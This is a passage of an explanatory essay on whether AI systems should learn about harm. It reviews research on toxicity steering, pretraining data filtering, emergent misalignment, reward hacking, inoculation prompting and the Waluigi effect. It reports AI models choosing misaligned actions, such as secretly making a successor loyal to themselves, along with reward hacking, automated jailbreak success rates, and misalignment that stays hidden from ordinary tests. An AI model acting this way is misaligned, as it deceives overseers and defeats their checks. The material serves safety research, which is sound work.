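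The researchers tested the idea on a toy model with four dimensions. Its training data came from three generators, each producing four distinct sequences, for twelve features in total. Twelve directions can't all be at right angles in four dimensions, and at least one pair must overlap by 0.43 or more. They then varied how much data one generator supplied. When it supplied little, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

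For the language models, the paper reports probe accuracy instead of this measure, which is hard to apply when nobody knows how many features a model has. Entanglement is therefore a plausible explanation of what happened next, but it was observed directly only in the toy model.

### Steering and further training

The researchers steered the models by shifting the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity while the models generated text. They tried three steering strengths and had an automatic rater score the output from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

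| Model and steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

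Without steering, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it. With weak steering, its toxicity score on ToxiGen fell to less than half that of the model trained without 4chan text, and its loss barely increased.

The 4chan model's advantage is smaller on the second set of prompts. The clean model under strong steering and the 4chan model under medium steering have similar losses, and they are about equally toxic on these prompts. Most of the advantage is on ToxiGen, which is about hostility to particular groups, and 4chan presumably contains a lot of that hostility.

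The loss figures, too, only partly support the entanglement explanation. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model, although it should do less damage in the 4chan model if the concept is better separated there. The same setting may be a stronger intervention in one model than in the other. But strong steering reduced toxicity by about the same amount per unit of added loss in both models. The 4chan model had the larger reduction per unit only under weak and medium steering.

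Other kinds of post-training gave mixed results. Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, left the clean model at 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 4chan model at 27.5. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates sample answers, left them at 39.3 and 37.6. So exposure to toxic text helped much more when later training included examples of what not to write. Simply instructing the models to be respectful brought them to 32.1 and 29.1.

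The researchers also tried an automated attack that searches for wording that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, it succeeded about 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the other. The difference is 15 requests out of 200, which could be due to chance.

When the proportion of toxic text rose above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. The researchers tested only toxicity, in models far smaller than those in commercial use, and they don't recommend a particular proportion for larger models. Training data may also affect a model's concept of insults differently from its concept of, say, negligence.

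### Explaining harm instead of deleting it

Developers can teach a model about harm without training it on unedited harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues compared filtering out harmful web pages with several ways of rewriting or labelling them. They scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then had similar post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests.

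At that point even the model pretrained on unfiltered data complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests. The researchers then trained the models further on school mathematics problems. The problems are harmless, but such training tends to make a model refuse harmful requests less often. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the one above.

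| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% |
| Plus harm tags, used to guide the model's output | 8.3% |

The rewritten pages kept the information but explained what was wrong with it. One original was a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that people did terrible things to others because of racism. For the worst pages, the researchers generated conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and gives a reason. They turned those conversations into articles for the moral education material.

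The tags were special markers that the researchers scattered through unsafe pages during pretraining so that the model learned to associate them with harm. When the finished model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by a tag. After the mathematics training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers had introduced the tags only in post-training, compared with about 8% when the tags had been there from the start.

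Maini and colleagues attribute the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% to the model never having seen unsafe patterns. This is weak evidence for premise (3), because the difference is only five percentage points and the filtered model wasn't ignorant of harm. It had seen harmful requests, along with refusals, in post-training. *Deep Ignorance* reports separate attacks on models from the same project, in which the filtered versions did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones. In both sets of results, filtering alone was a poor way to make refusals last.

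The larger improvements came from adding accounts of harm, which suggests that a model can learn from descriptions and refusals without the original abuse. Explaining *why* things are wrong may not have helped most. The paper says that this moral education brought the largest gain, but its chart shows the smallest gain of any step, at about two points. The text gives a final figure of 20.0%, compared with 23.0% in the chart, but even then the gain would be smaller than those from the rewriting or the refusals.

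*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern for text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems helped more than only filtering out discussion of badly behaved ones.

These results fit premise (3), which counts descriptions and instruction as modelling harm. They don't support the view that a model needs recordings of harm, such as guests being poisoned.

### Removing the means

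Filtering has worked better for removing knowledge of how to do something. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats. Its stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8% to 10% of the total. On a version of a biological-threat test in which the models judged each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't suffer.

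The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still more resistant to learning it than models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed in post-training. Further training on harmless data quickly undid the suppression, but it didn't give the filtered models the knowledge that had been kept out.

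But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Adding a suppression method in post-training made the models worse at using such passages. However, combining the passages with retraining defeated every defence the researchers tested.

They also tried teaching the models false biology, thinking that wrong beliefs would be even harder to correct than missing knowledge would be to fill in. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the test instead. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

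Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a smaller effect at Anthropic. They filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

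(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

They found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities at that setting. But the model trained on unfiltered data knew little of the subject, so the experiment provides less evidence than *Deep Ignorance* of how well filtering works on a model that would otherwise be knowledgeable.

These studies are good evidence that developers can keep a model ignorant of the means of causing harm. They don't test premise (3), because nobody tried to remove the idea that killing people with a disease is bad for them. *Deep Ignorance* distinguishes between knowledge and propensities, which its researchers call speculation. This distinction would explain why filtering succeeded in these studies but had poor results for toxicity. A precise fact appears in few documents, so a filter can catch most of them.

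### Whether a filtered model can still learn to refuse

A model trained without a subject may not know how to behave when somebody raises it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared three filters. The first dropped whole medical documents. The second left medical tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them, much as Wang and colleagues did with risky text for the opposite purpose. The third replaced each medical token with a blank.

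Blanking out tokens removed the most knowledge. An unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained this way, and about 1/30 to match the model trained with whole documents removed.

The researchers then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer others normally, and tested them on new questions of both kinds. Models trained with blanks refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. Models that had seen the medical tokens without learning to predict them refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole documents removed refused almost as many ordinary questions as health questions.

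A model can learn to behave well in a domain where it has almost no knowledge, at least if behaving well means refusing. Rathi and Radford think it does this by separating tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't. Probes could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in the larger filtered models as in the unfiltered ones. They had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, as one would expect if the model represents all medical words similarly because they are unfamiliar.

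Training a system to refuse requests on certain subjects is another way of avoiding harm without representing it, much like the pessimistic agent's avoidance of whatever it has not seen before. A kitchen assistant trained this way might decline any request that mentions an allergy. It would never serve satay to the guest with the peanut allergy, but it couldn't suggest the chicken or distinguish a host who wants to protect her from one who wants to kill her. Its makers would also have to know in advance to train it to refuse requests about allergies.

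The method may not work for toxicity. Medical terms are mostly missing from the filtered data, but toxic statements usually consist of words that still appear in it. A model that relies on unfamiliar words to detect danger would miss a cruel remark in plain English.

### The filter has to know what harm is

When harmful text is filtered out, whoever builds the filter needs a concept of harm instead of the model. Similarly, the company that kept only successful dinners needed someone to watch every recording and decide which dinners had gone wrong. The theorems on learning from good examples also depend on such a judgment, since they assume that someone has already removed every bad example.

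The filters in these experiments learned from a great deal of harmful or sensitive material, so each model trained on the filtered data depended on another system that had modelled harm. Maini and colleagues trained their filter on 10,000 pages that GPT-4, a large general-purpose model, had scored for safety. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* came from more than 24,000 documents about dual-use biology. Chen and colleagues had no labelled examples of dangerous text, so they generated some with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lacked the usual refusals.

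Filters can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues compared several on examples that Claude had written. Claude did best when prompted with a definition of harm, scoring 0.96 on a measure where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. A smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when the researchers added Claude's judgement as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that real documents differ from the invented ones, and that harm is too subtle to define in a prompt and easier to learn from labelled examples.

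In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters that developers use on pretraining data: a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms, and two trained classifiers. They ran all four on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and looked at what happened to those that mentioned particular groups.

Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual terms flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. The figures were 61% for women and 47% for men. The filters' results also differed widely. The same list flagged 99% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, while one of the classifiers flagged fewer than 1% of them. Two developers using different filters could therefore remove quite different sentences and each call their data clean.

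The filters missed harm as well. Stranisci and colleagues took sentences that no filter had flagged and ran three guardrails on them. Guardrails are models that check prompts and answers for harm once a system is in use. Much of what they flagged concerned privacy, intellectual property or illegal acts, which the filters were never designed to catch. But one guardrail also flagged 2,948 sentences for kinds of harm that three of the filters do target, such as hateful or toxic language.

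Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. That figure can't be applied to filtered text in general, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two students are a small panel. One classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a little skin off a wart to examine it, and a student wanted to keep it for people who have warts. The students also often wanted to keep text about hatred because it was first-person testimony.

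Testimony matters a great deal for premise (3). People who describe being abused often quote the abuse, so filtering by a word list can remove their accounts along with abusers' messages. The model then loses some of the best evidence of what it is like to be hurt, as well as examples of how to hurt people.

### How ignorant the filtered models were

Nobody appears to have shown that any large language model is completely ignorant of harm. The "clean" model in the 4chan experiment could write toxic text and had a direction for toxicity. The biology models lacked one kind of dangerous knowledge, but their filter wasn't designed to remove text about murder, illness or grief. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's much larger model, with 501 billion parameters, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, which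 suggests that it isn't ignorant of harm either.

Models can also learn from the small amounts of harmful text that filters miss. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them. A model can probably learn something about harm in the same way from scattered mentions of people being hurt, which are much more common than French quotations.

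The experiments therefore show what happens when a model reads *less* about one kind of harm. A model that reads less toxic text gets worse at recognising toxicity, and later training has a weaker representation to build on. This supports a graded version of premise (3), in which more exposure gives a better representation, but it doesn't show what would happen with no exposure. The model might fail completely to recognise harm, or it might work out a good deal about harm from its general knowledge of what people want.

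To train a system that has never modelled harm, researchers would need text with no warnings, apologies or medical advice, and hardly any fiction. Removing every description of injury wouldn't be enough, because a model could still infer harm from a passage about a cook who scrubs her pan before each meal or a woman who takes the stairs every day to avoid one colleague. A filter for toxic language would remove neither passage.

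## How learning about harm can make a system worse

The filtering experiments measured what a model loses when it reads less about harm, but a model might be better off not reading some of that material. A developer who turns a language model into an assistant uses it to predict what an assistant would do next, and the assistant acts on that prediction. Suppose the kitchen assistant has read hundreds of murder mysteries in which the cook is the poisoner. Once its developers tell it that it is a cook, it may predict that the cook will poison the food, and then do so. Its model of harm would then be a cause of harm, because an assistant that had never read about poisoners would not have learned to make that prediction.

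### Stories about machines that misbehave

When the stories are about AI, researchers call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against its developers' intentions. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a controlled test. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the training data about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed every document that matched a list of terms. The terms ranged from fictional villains such as HAL 9000 to everyday vocabulary such as "large language models", and matched 9.3% of the main pretraining text.

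The other models were trained on ordinary text plus invented news reports, research papers, lectures and film plots. In each of these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either badly or well. For some models, the researchers added the documents throughout training, at about 1% of the text. For others, they added them only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of pretraining, or in a short extra stage at the very end.

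To measure misalignment, the researchers gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action in 2,671 scenarios when the prompt identified the model as an AI.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
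|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining | 67% | 47% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 48% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good examples added in midtraining | 6% | 20% |
| Good examples added at the very end | 1% | 14% |

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text did little better than that, and including bad examples throughout training only brought it down to the level of guessing. Those examples had no effect on another 1,503 scenarios from a textbook, for which the researchers had written no documents. Bad examples added late in training are better evidence that reading about misbehaviour can cause it, because they pushed misaligned choices well above half on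 both sets of scenarios.

Good examples had a larger effect than filtering, and models got most of the benefit even when they read the examples late in training. Adding the examples in a short stage at the end took about a tenth as much invented text as adding them throughout, yet the two versions were only two percentage points apart after post-training. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four points.

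The third row of the table shows that the model that read bad examples throughout ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model after post-training, which counts against the view that ignorance is safest. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, much as 4chan text made toxicity easier to steer away from. But models that read such documents late ended up worse than the ordinary one, and nobody has explained why the timing matters so much. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each version, so chance may account for some of the differences.

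The good examples also covered the same situations as the test, and in many of them the AI considers the misaligned action before turning it down. General fiction about kind machines, including a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, had much less effect. The researchers think this may be because most of a novel is about other things.

Filtering out discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31% before post-training, which is evidence that ignorance can help. The researchers still say they don't expect to recommend it, mainly because a model that had read nothing about misaligned AI would reason badly about it. Such a model would be less useful for alignment research and would give policymakers and the public poor advice about the risks. Filtering also added little once a model had read the good examples. After post-training, a model with both made the misaligned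 choice 11% of the time, compared with 12% for good examples alone.

It is also unclear how far this would apply to a more capable system. Power is useful for almost any goal, and a system that plans well can work that out without reading stories about machines that seize power. Removing those stories from the training data might then hide early signs of power-seeking without removing its cause.

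### Bad behaviour that spreads

Training a model to produce bad behaviour can do more damage than having it only read about such behaviour, as the models in that study did. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and several of the same researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it, without warning them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

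Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved. So did models trained on the same insecure code when the users in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The insecure code was identical whether or not users had asked for it, so the model that misbehaved seems to have picked up what the code implied about whoever would write it for an unsuspecting user.

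That provides a good argument for keeping models ignorant of harm. To get from writing insecure code to praising Nazis, a model needs some idea of a malicious character that does both. A model without that idea might learn insecure code only as a quirk of style.

An Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) partly supports this. It studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), reward hacking led to emergent misalignment, but not after the researchers had used pretraining-style documents to break the model's association between reward hacking and being bad. So a fault can spread because the model associates it with badness. But the documents only changed whether the model classed reward hacking as bad, and did not remove its knowledge of badness.

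Filtering bad examples out of the original training data has not protected models from later training on harmful advice. *Alignment Pretraining* further trained four of its models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on almost nothing about AI and the one trained on the most text about good AI, and none did consistently better than the rest. The filter had removed discussion of AI but not of human malice, so the study did not test a model that knew nothing about harm.

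It would also be hard to know what to remove, because text that no filter for harmful content would catch can still cause misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for solos on an out-of-tune recorder, produced some emergent misalignment.

Diluting the bad examples can hide the problem from ordinary tests without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The other recipes were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry.

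The same thing happened with code on a larger scale. After training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% good conversation, GPT-4o seemed aligned in ordinary tests, with under 0.4% misaligned answers, but the rate was 25% when the researchers told it to put its answers in a code template. Training on good conversation after the insecure code worked better. With 10,000 such examples, only 0.4% of answers in the code template were misaligned.

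### The Waluigi conjecture

In 2023 the writer Cleo Nardo conjectured that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Nardo named this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games.

One argument that learning about harm can make a system worse is that an honest assistant and a dishonest one are nearly the same character. To play an honest assistant, a model has to represent honesty, and reversing that one trait gives a liar with the same voice and knowledge. The model was also trained on a lot of fiction in which a helpful character turns out to be the villain. And people tend to write rules where someone has broken them, so a rule against causing harm can make a setting seem less safe.

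Nardo also argued that a model can switch from the good character to the bad one more easily than back. Suppose a sincere assistant always behaves well, an impostor behaves well in 99 answers out of 100, and the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its character is sincere. A hundred good answers in a row would raise those odds only to about 270 to 1, because an impostor could easily have given them too. A single bad answer would reduce them to zero, because a sincere assistant would never have given it.

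The last step assumes that a sincere assistant never gives a bad answer. Suppose instead that it gives one in 10,000 answers, while an impostor gives one in 100. If the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of sincerity, one bad answer makes them about even, and further good answers improve them again. The argument therefore describes a risk for a model that expects good characters to be perfect, and whether real models expect this is an empirical question.

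To check its scenarios, *Alignment Pretraining* gave them to GPT-5.2. The model chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to pick what a misaligned AI would. It could identify the misaligned action almost every time and still avoid it, which counts against the idea that such knowledge must make a system behave badly. But a single instruction was enough to make it choose that action.

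That isn't the Waluigi effect, however. To establish the effect, someone would have to show that training in the good trait made the reversal *easier*. If it did, the model that had read the most about good AI might be the easiest to turn with bad medical advice, but it wasn't consistently easier or harder to turn than the others. The conjecture may still hold for other kinds of training or for cleverly written prompts.

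### AI that does not model people

In 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for more research on building highly capable AI without any *human models*, not just without models of harm. By human models they meant models of what people want, think or approve of.

Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern was checking the system's work. Suppose the kitchen assistant plans a menu and the host reviews it. If the assistant has learned only about food and immunology, a menu that looks safe to the host probably is safe. If it has also learned what the host tends to notice, it can search for menus that *look* safe, which may be easier to find than menus that are safe. The host's approval is then weaker evidence that the menu is safe. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

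They were also worried about bugs. A bug in a system that knows nothing about people will probably make it useless, or dangerous by accident, but a bug in a system that knows what people hate can make it produce exactly what they hate. OpenAI had a harmless case of this in 2019, when it was training GPT-2 on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward and of the penalty that kept the text natural. OpenAI had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else, and did so fluently. The harm-penalised utility *U − λh* has the same weakness, because a system with the wrong sign on *λ* would seek out the harm it had learned to measure.

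If a system cares about people, someone could also exploit it by threatening to hurt them. A system that understands people well is also better placed to manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant say that a system that models humans is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that manipulates them. One critic thought this sounded like magic, since a program that predicts which crimes the police will solve is not nearly a program for committing the perfect crime. The criticism seems fair for a narrow program with one output, but less so for a system that can already plan and act, because it can directly use a prediction of how someone will react.

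Nick Bostrom discusses a further worry in *Superintelligence* (2014). To learn about human psychology, a machine might simulate people in such detail that the simulations were themselves conscious. If it simulated people in agony to study the effects, it would cause real agony. Bostrom calls this kind of mistreatment *mind crime*.

This risk depends on how detailed the model is. A doctor can predict that a patient will be in pain without creating a second being that suffers. A kitchen assistant needs to know that peanuts would stop this guest's breathing and that this would be terrible for her, but a few sentences are enough to record that. Bostrom's worry is therefore a reason to keep models of suffering coarse, but not a strong reason to do without them. Nobody knows how much detail is safe, because there is no accepted test for whether a computation feels anything.

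Kumar and Garrabrant didn't consider their arguments decisive, and they acknowledged the difficulties. A system that has no idea what people want is hard to put to good use. Designing a transport network, for example, involves people from the start, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. Developers would have to turn every vague wish into an exact specification by hand, and such specifications tend to leave out things people care about.

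One reply describes the loss in terms of information. A very capable system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. "Prefer actions with little impact" supplies only a few bits. A system with enough bits to be really useful would understand people well, with all the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. Their approach would therefore help mainly if developers were able to hold back from building the most useful systems, which competition makes unlikely. A system might also model people implicitly, which would be harder to spot than explicit modelling.

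A few safeguards that don't depend on understanding people may still be worth having. Suppose three safeguards each work 60% of the time, and any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. If they fail independently, all three fail in 0.4³ = 6.4% of cases, but if they all rely on the same faulty model of what people want, that could rise to 40%. The impact penalties and the pessimistic agent could therefore be useful as a second line of defence, even if they are poor substitutes for knowing what harm is.

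In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of the idea that he called STEM AI. Developers would train a powerful system only on science, engineering and mathematics, keep data about people away from it, and inspect it to check that it hadn't started to model them. The system could help design a drug or a reactor but would be little use for running a company.

STEM AI would know the means of harm but be ignorant of harm itself, like the assistant that understood immunology and gave a guest's death no importance. It couldn't manipulate the host. But if someone phrased the question as chemistry, it could work out which protein would close a throat fastest, and it would have no reason to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* did the opposite and filtered out knowledge of the means. A developer worried about murderous users should prefer that kind of filtering, while one worried about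 a scheming machine has more reason to be interested in STEM AI.

### Keeping the knowledge and marking it as bad

Developers can also label bad behaviour in the training data and still let the model learn about it. For pretraining, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues (2023) put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each passage according to an automatic score, then asked the finished model for "good" text. This *conditional pretraining* greatly reduced unwanted output, and the model still learned from the passages marked as bad. Maini and colleagues later used the harm tags in a similar way.

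Inoculation prompting applies a similar idea to later training. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capitals. Normally the model picks up both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and then tested the model without it, the model answered new questions in English but still often in capitals.

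The researchers then used the same method for malice, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code, reward hacking or odd tastes. Once the instruction was removed, these models showed far less emergent misalignment than models trained without it. They still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code.

The instruction probably works by making the bad examples less surprising to the model. Training changes a model in proportion to how badly it predicted the text. If a model gives a malicious answer a probability of 0.01, its loss is −log 0.01 ≈ 4.6. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.5, the loss is only 0.69, and training pushes the model less towards becoming malicious in general. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, in a parallel paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that bring out the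 bad behaviour more strongly before training protect better against it afterwards. Developers can therefore compare instructions before training a model on any of them.

Inoculation works only if the model understands the instruction. Tan and colleagues tried a meaningless string and a bland sentence about writing code, and neither helped. In another test, they first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. So inoculation couldn't protect a model with no notion of malice from becoming malicious. This is one of the better arguments against keeping a model ignorant of harm, because if harmful examples slipped past a filter, the model would have no way to distinguish the behaviour in them from its own.

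Inoculation does not protect completely, however. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with a larger set of harmless ones. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the biographical answers. When the researchers inoculated models by including the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, seven of ten did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers gave the instruction again after training, the rate was close to 100%. Telling the models *never* to adopt unexpected characters also made them claim to be Hitler in many cases.

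Naming a trait in order to forbid it brought the trait out, which looks like the Waluigi effect. But the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had a similar effect in some models, which suggests that the effect depends on resemblance to the training instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports that reading. It reports that prompts best revive a suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state close to its state during inoculation, and that this closeness predicts the effect better than the wording does.

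O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to build a cleaner boundary by inventing a token with no previous meaning. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on roughly 300 million tokens of documents about it. The documents describe a quarantine in which AIs may misbehave so that researchers can study them. In one, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. A note adds that this could be a heart attack and that outside the quarantine the AI would have told the user to call for help.

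Next they trained the model to give risky advice, with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token.

| | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Token in the instructions, no documents about it | 49% | 41% |
| Documents about several kinds of misbehaviour | 21% | 17% |

Documents about rogue AIs or malicious users helped even though they weren't about risky advice, so the model had learned something more general than a list of forbidden answers. But the benefit didn't carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Prompts similar to those used in training also brought back some of the bad behaviour without the token. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, worked better against risky advice and about as well against broader misalignment.

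### Describing, exhibiting and condemning

A model can learn about harm in several ways, which seem to affect it differently. It can be trained on text that describes harm, such as newspaper reports, or trained to give harmful answers itself. Either kind of training material can also include a judgement that the harm is bad.

Training on examples of harmful behaviour seems to be the most dangerous way for a system to learn about harm. A few thousand examples of insecure code changed how GPT-4o behaved in unrelated conversations, while billions of tokens about misbehaving AI, spread through pretraining, left a model better behaved than average after post-training. These results are hard to compare directly because the models and tests were different. Descriptions of misbehaving AI also did lasting damage when they came late in training.

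Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, made a more direct comparison, though with good behaviour rather than bad. They gave models 190 million tokens of documents about AI dispatchers who choose crews for trading ships according to a charter. They then trained the models on 8,192 sample decisions in which following the charter meant choosing the cheapest crew. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the samples changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, that model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

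Here a very small amount of practice overrode a very large amount of reading. The models also learned more from reading demonstrations than descriptions. In another test, the sample decisions covered only five of the charter's seven rules. After reading about the other two, the largest model followed them 53% of the time, up from 19%, but the gain shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed dispatchers applying those two rules with general accounts of dispatchers who obeyed them. If bad behaviour works the same way, reading that cooks have poisoned guests is less likely to make a kitchen assistant dangerous than training it on a handful of examples in which it serves poison.

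The effect of condemning harm is harder to isolate. The good examples in *Alignment Pretraining* worked well, and many of them explain why an AI rejected the bad option. But they also show an AI behaving well, so the study can't separate the effect of the judgement from that of the example. The insecure code that users requested for teaching is better evidence that framing matters, because only the reason for the request changed, while the answers stayed the same. Even so, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on these exchanges gave misaligned answers 7% of the time when a question resembled the requests.

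Condemning a behaviour may also carry a risk. In the reward-hacking experiment, the fault spread because the model associated it with being bad, and it stopped spreading when the researchers removed that association. Suppose the kitchen company teaches its assistant that only a villain would hide a mistake from the host, and then rewards it on busy nights for menus that hide one. The assistant has then practised something it learned to see as villainous, and might start to behave like a villain in other ways. An assistant that saw hiding the mistake as merely sloppy would have less to generalise from. A developer who teaches a model that something is wicked therefore has to make sure that later training doesn't reward it.

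## How much about harm a designer must specify

A developer who wants a system to know about harm still has to decide how much of that knowledge to write down. A well-known argument that the developer would have to write down almost all of it uses the example of a machine that can't think. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks you to imagine that your elderly mother is inside a burning building and you can't go in to fetch her because you use a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until the outcome you chose happens.

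Because the pump can't take instructions in English, you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to favour futures in which she ends up further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the instruction. The pump also has a button to press if you regret a wish, but it steers away from futures in which you press the button, so a burning beam falls on you as you reach for it.

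If you added a rule against explosions, she could still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new rule excludes only one disaster. Requiring that she survive wouldn't be enough either, because you also care whether she is left with terrible burns or lasting trauma. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her life, but not the death of a neighbour.

Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". Size here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all the judgements a person would make. He points out that this length need not be small just because it is finite.

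A designer who only wants to prevent harm still has to answer most of Yudkowsky's questions about the rescue. Those questions are about who would end up worse off and by how much, and the utility function *U* in every formula for harm has to specify both.

### What the machine has to be like

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the machine gives no weight to anything the wish leaves out. The second is that people care about many separate things, so the machine can satisfy a wish while damaging something the wish omits. The third is that the machine optimizes for its target strongly enough to reach outcomes that would otherwise almost never happen.

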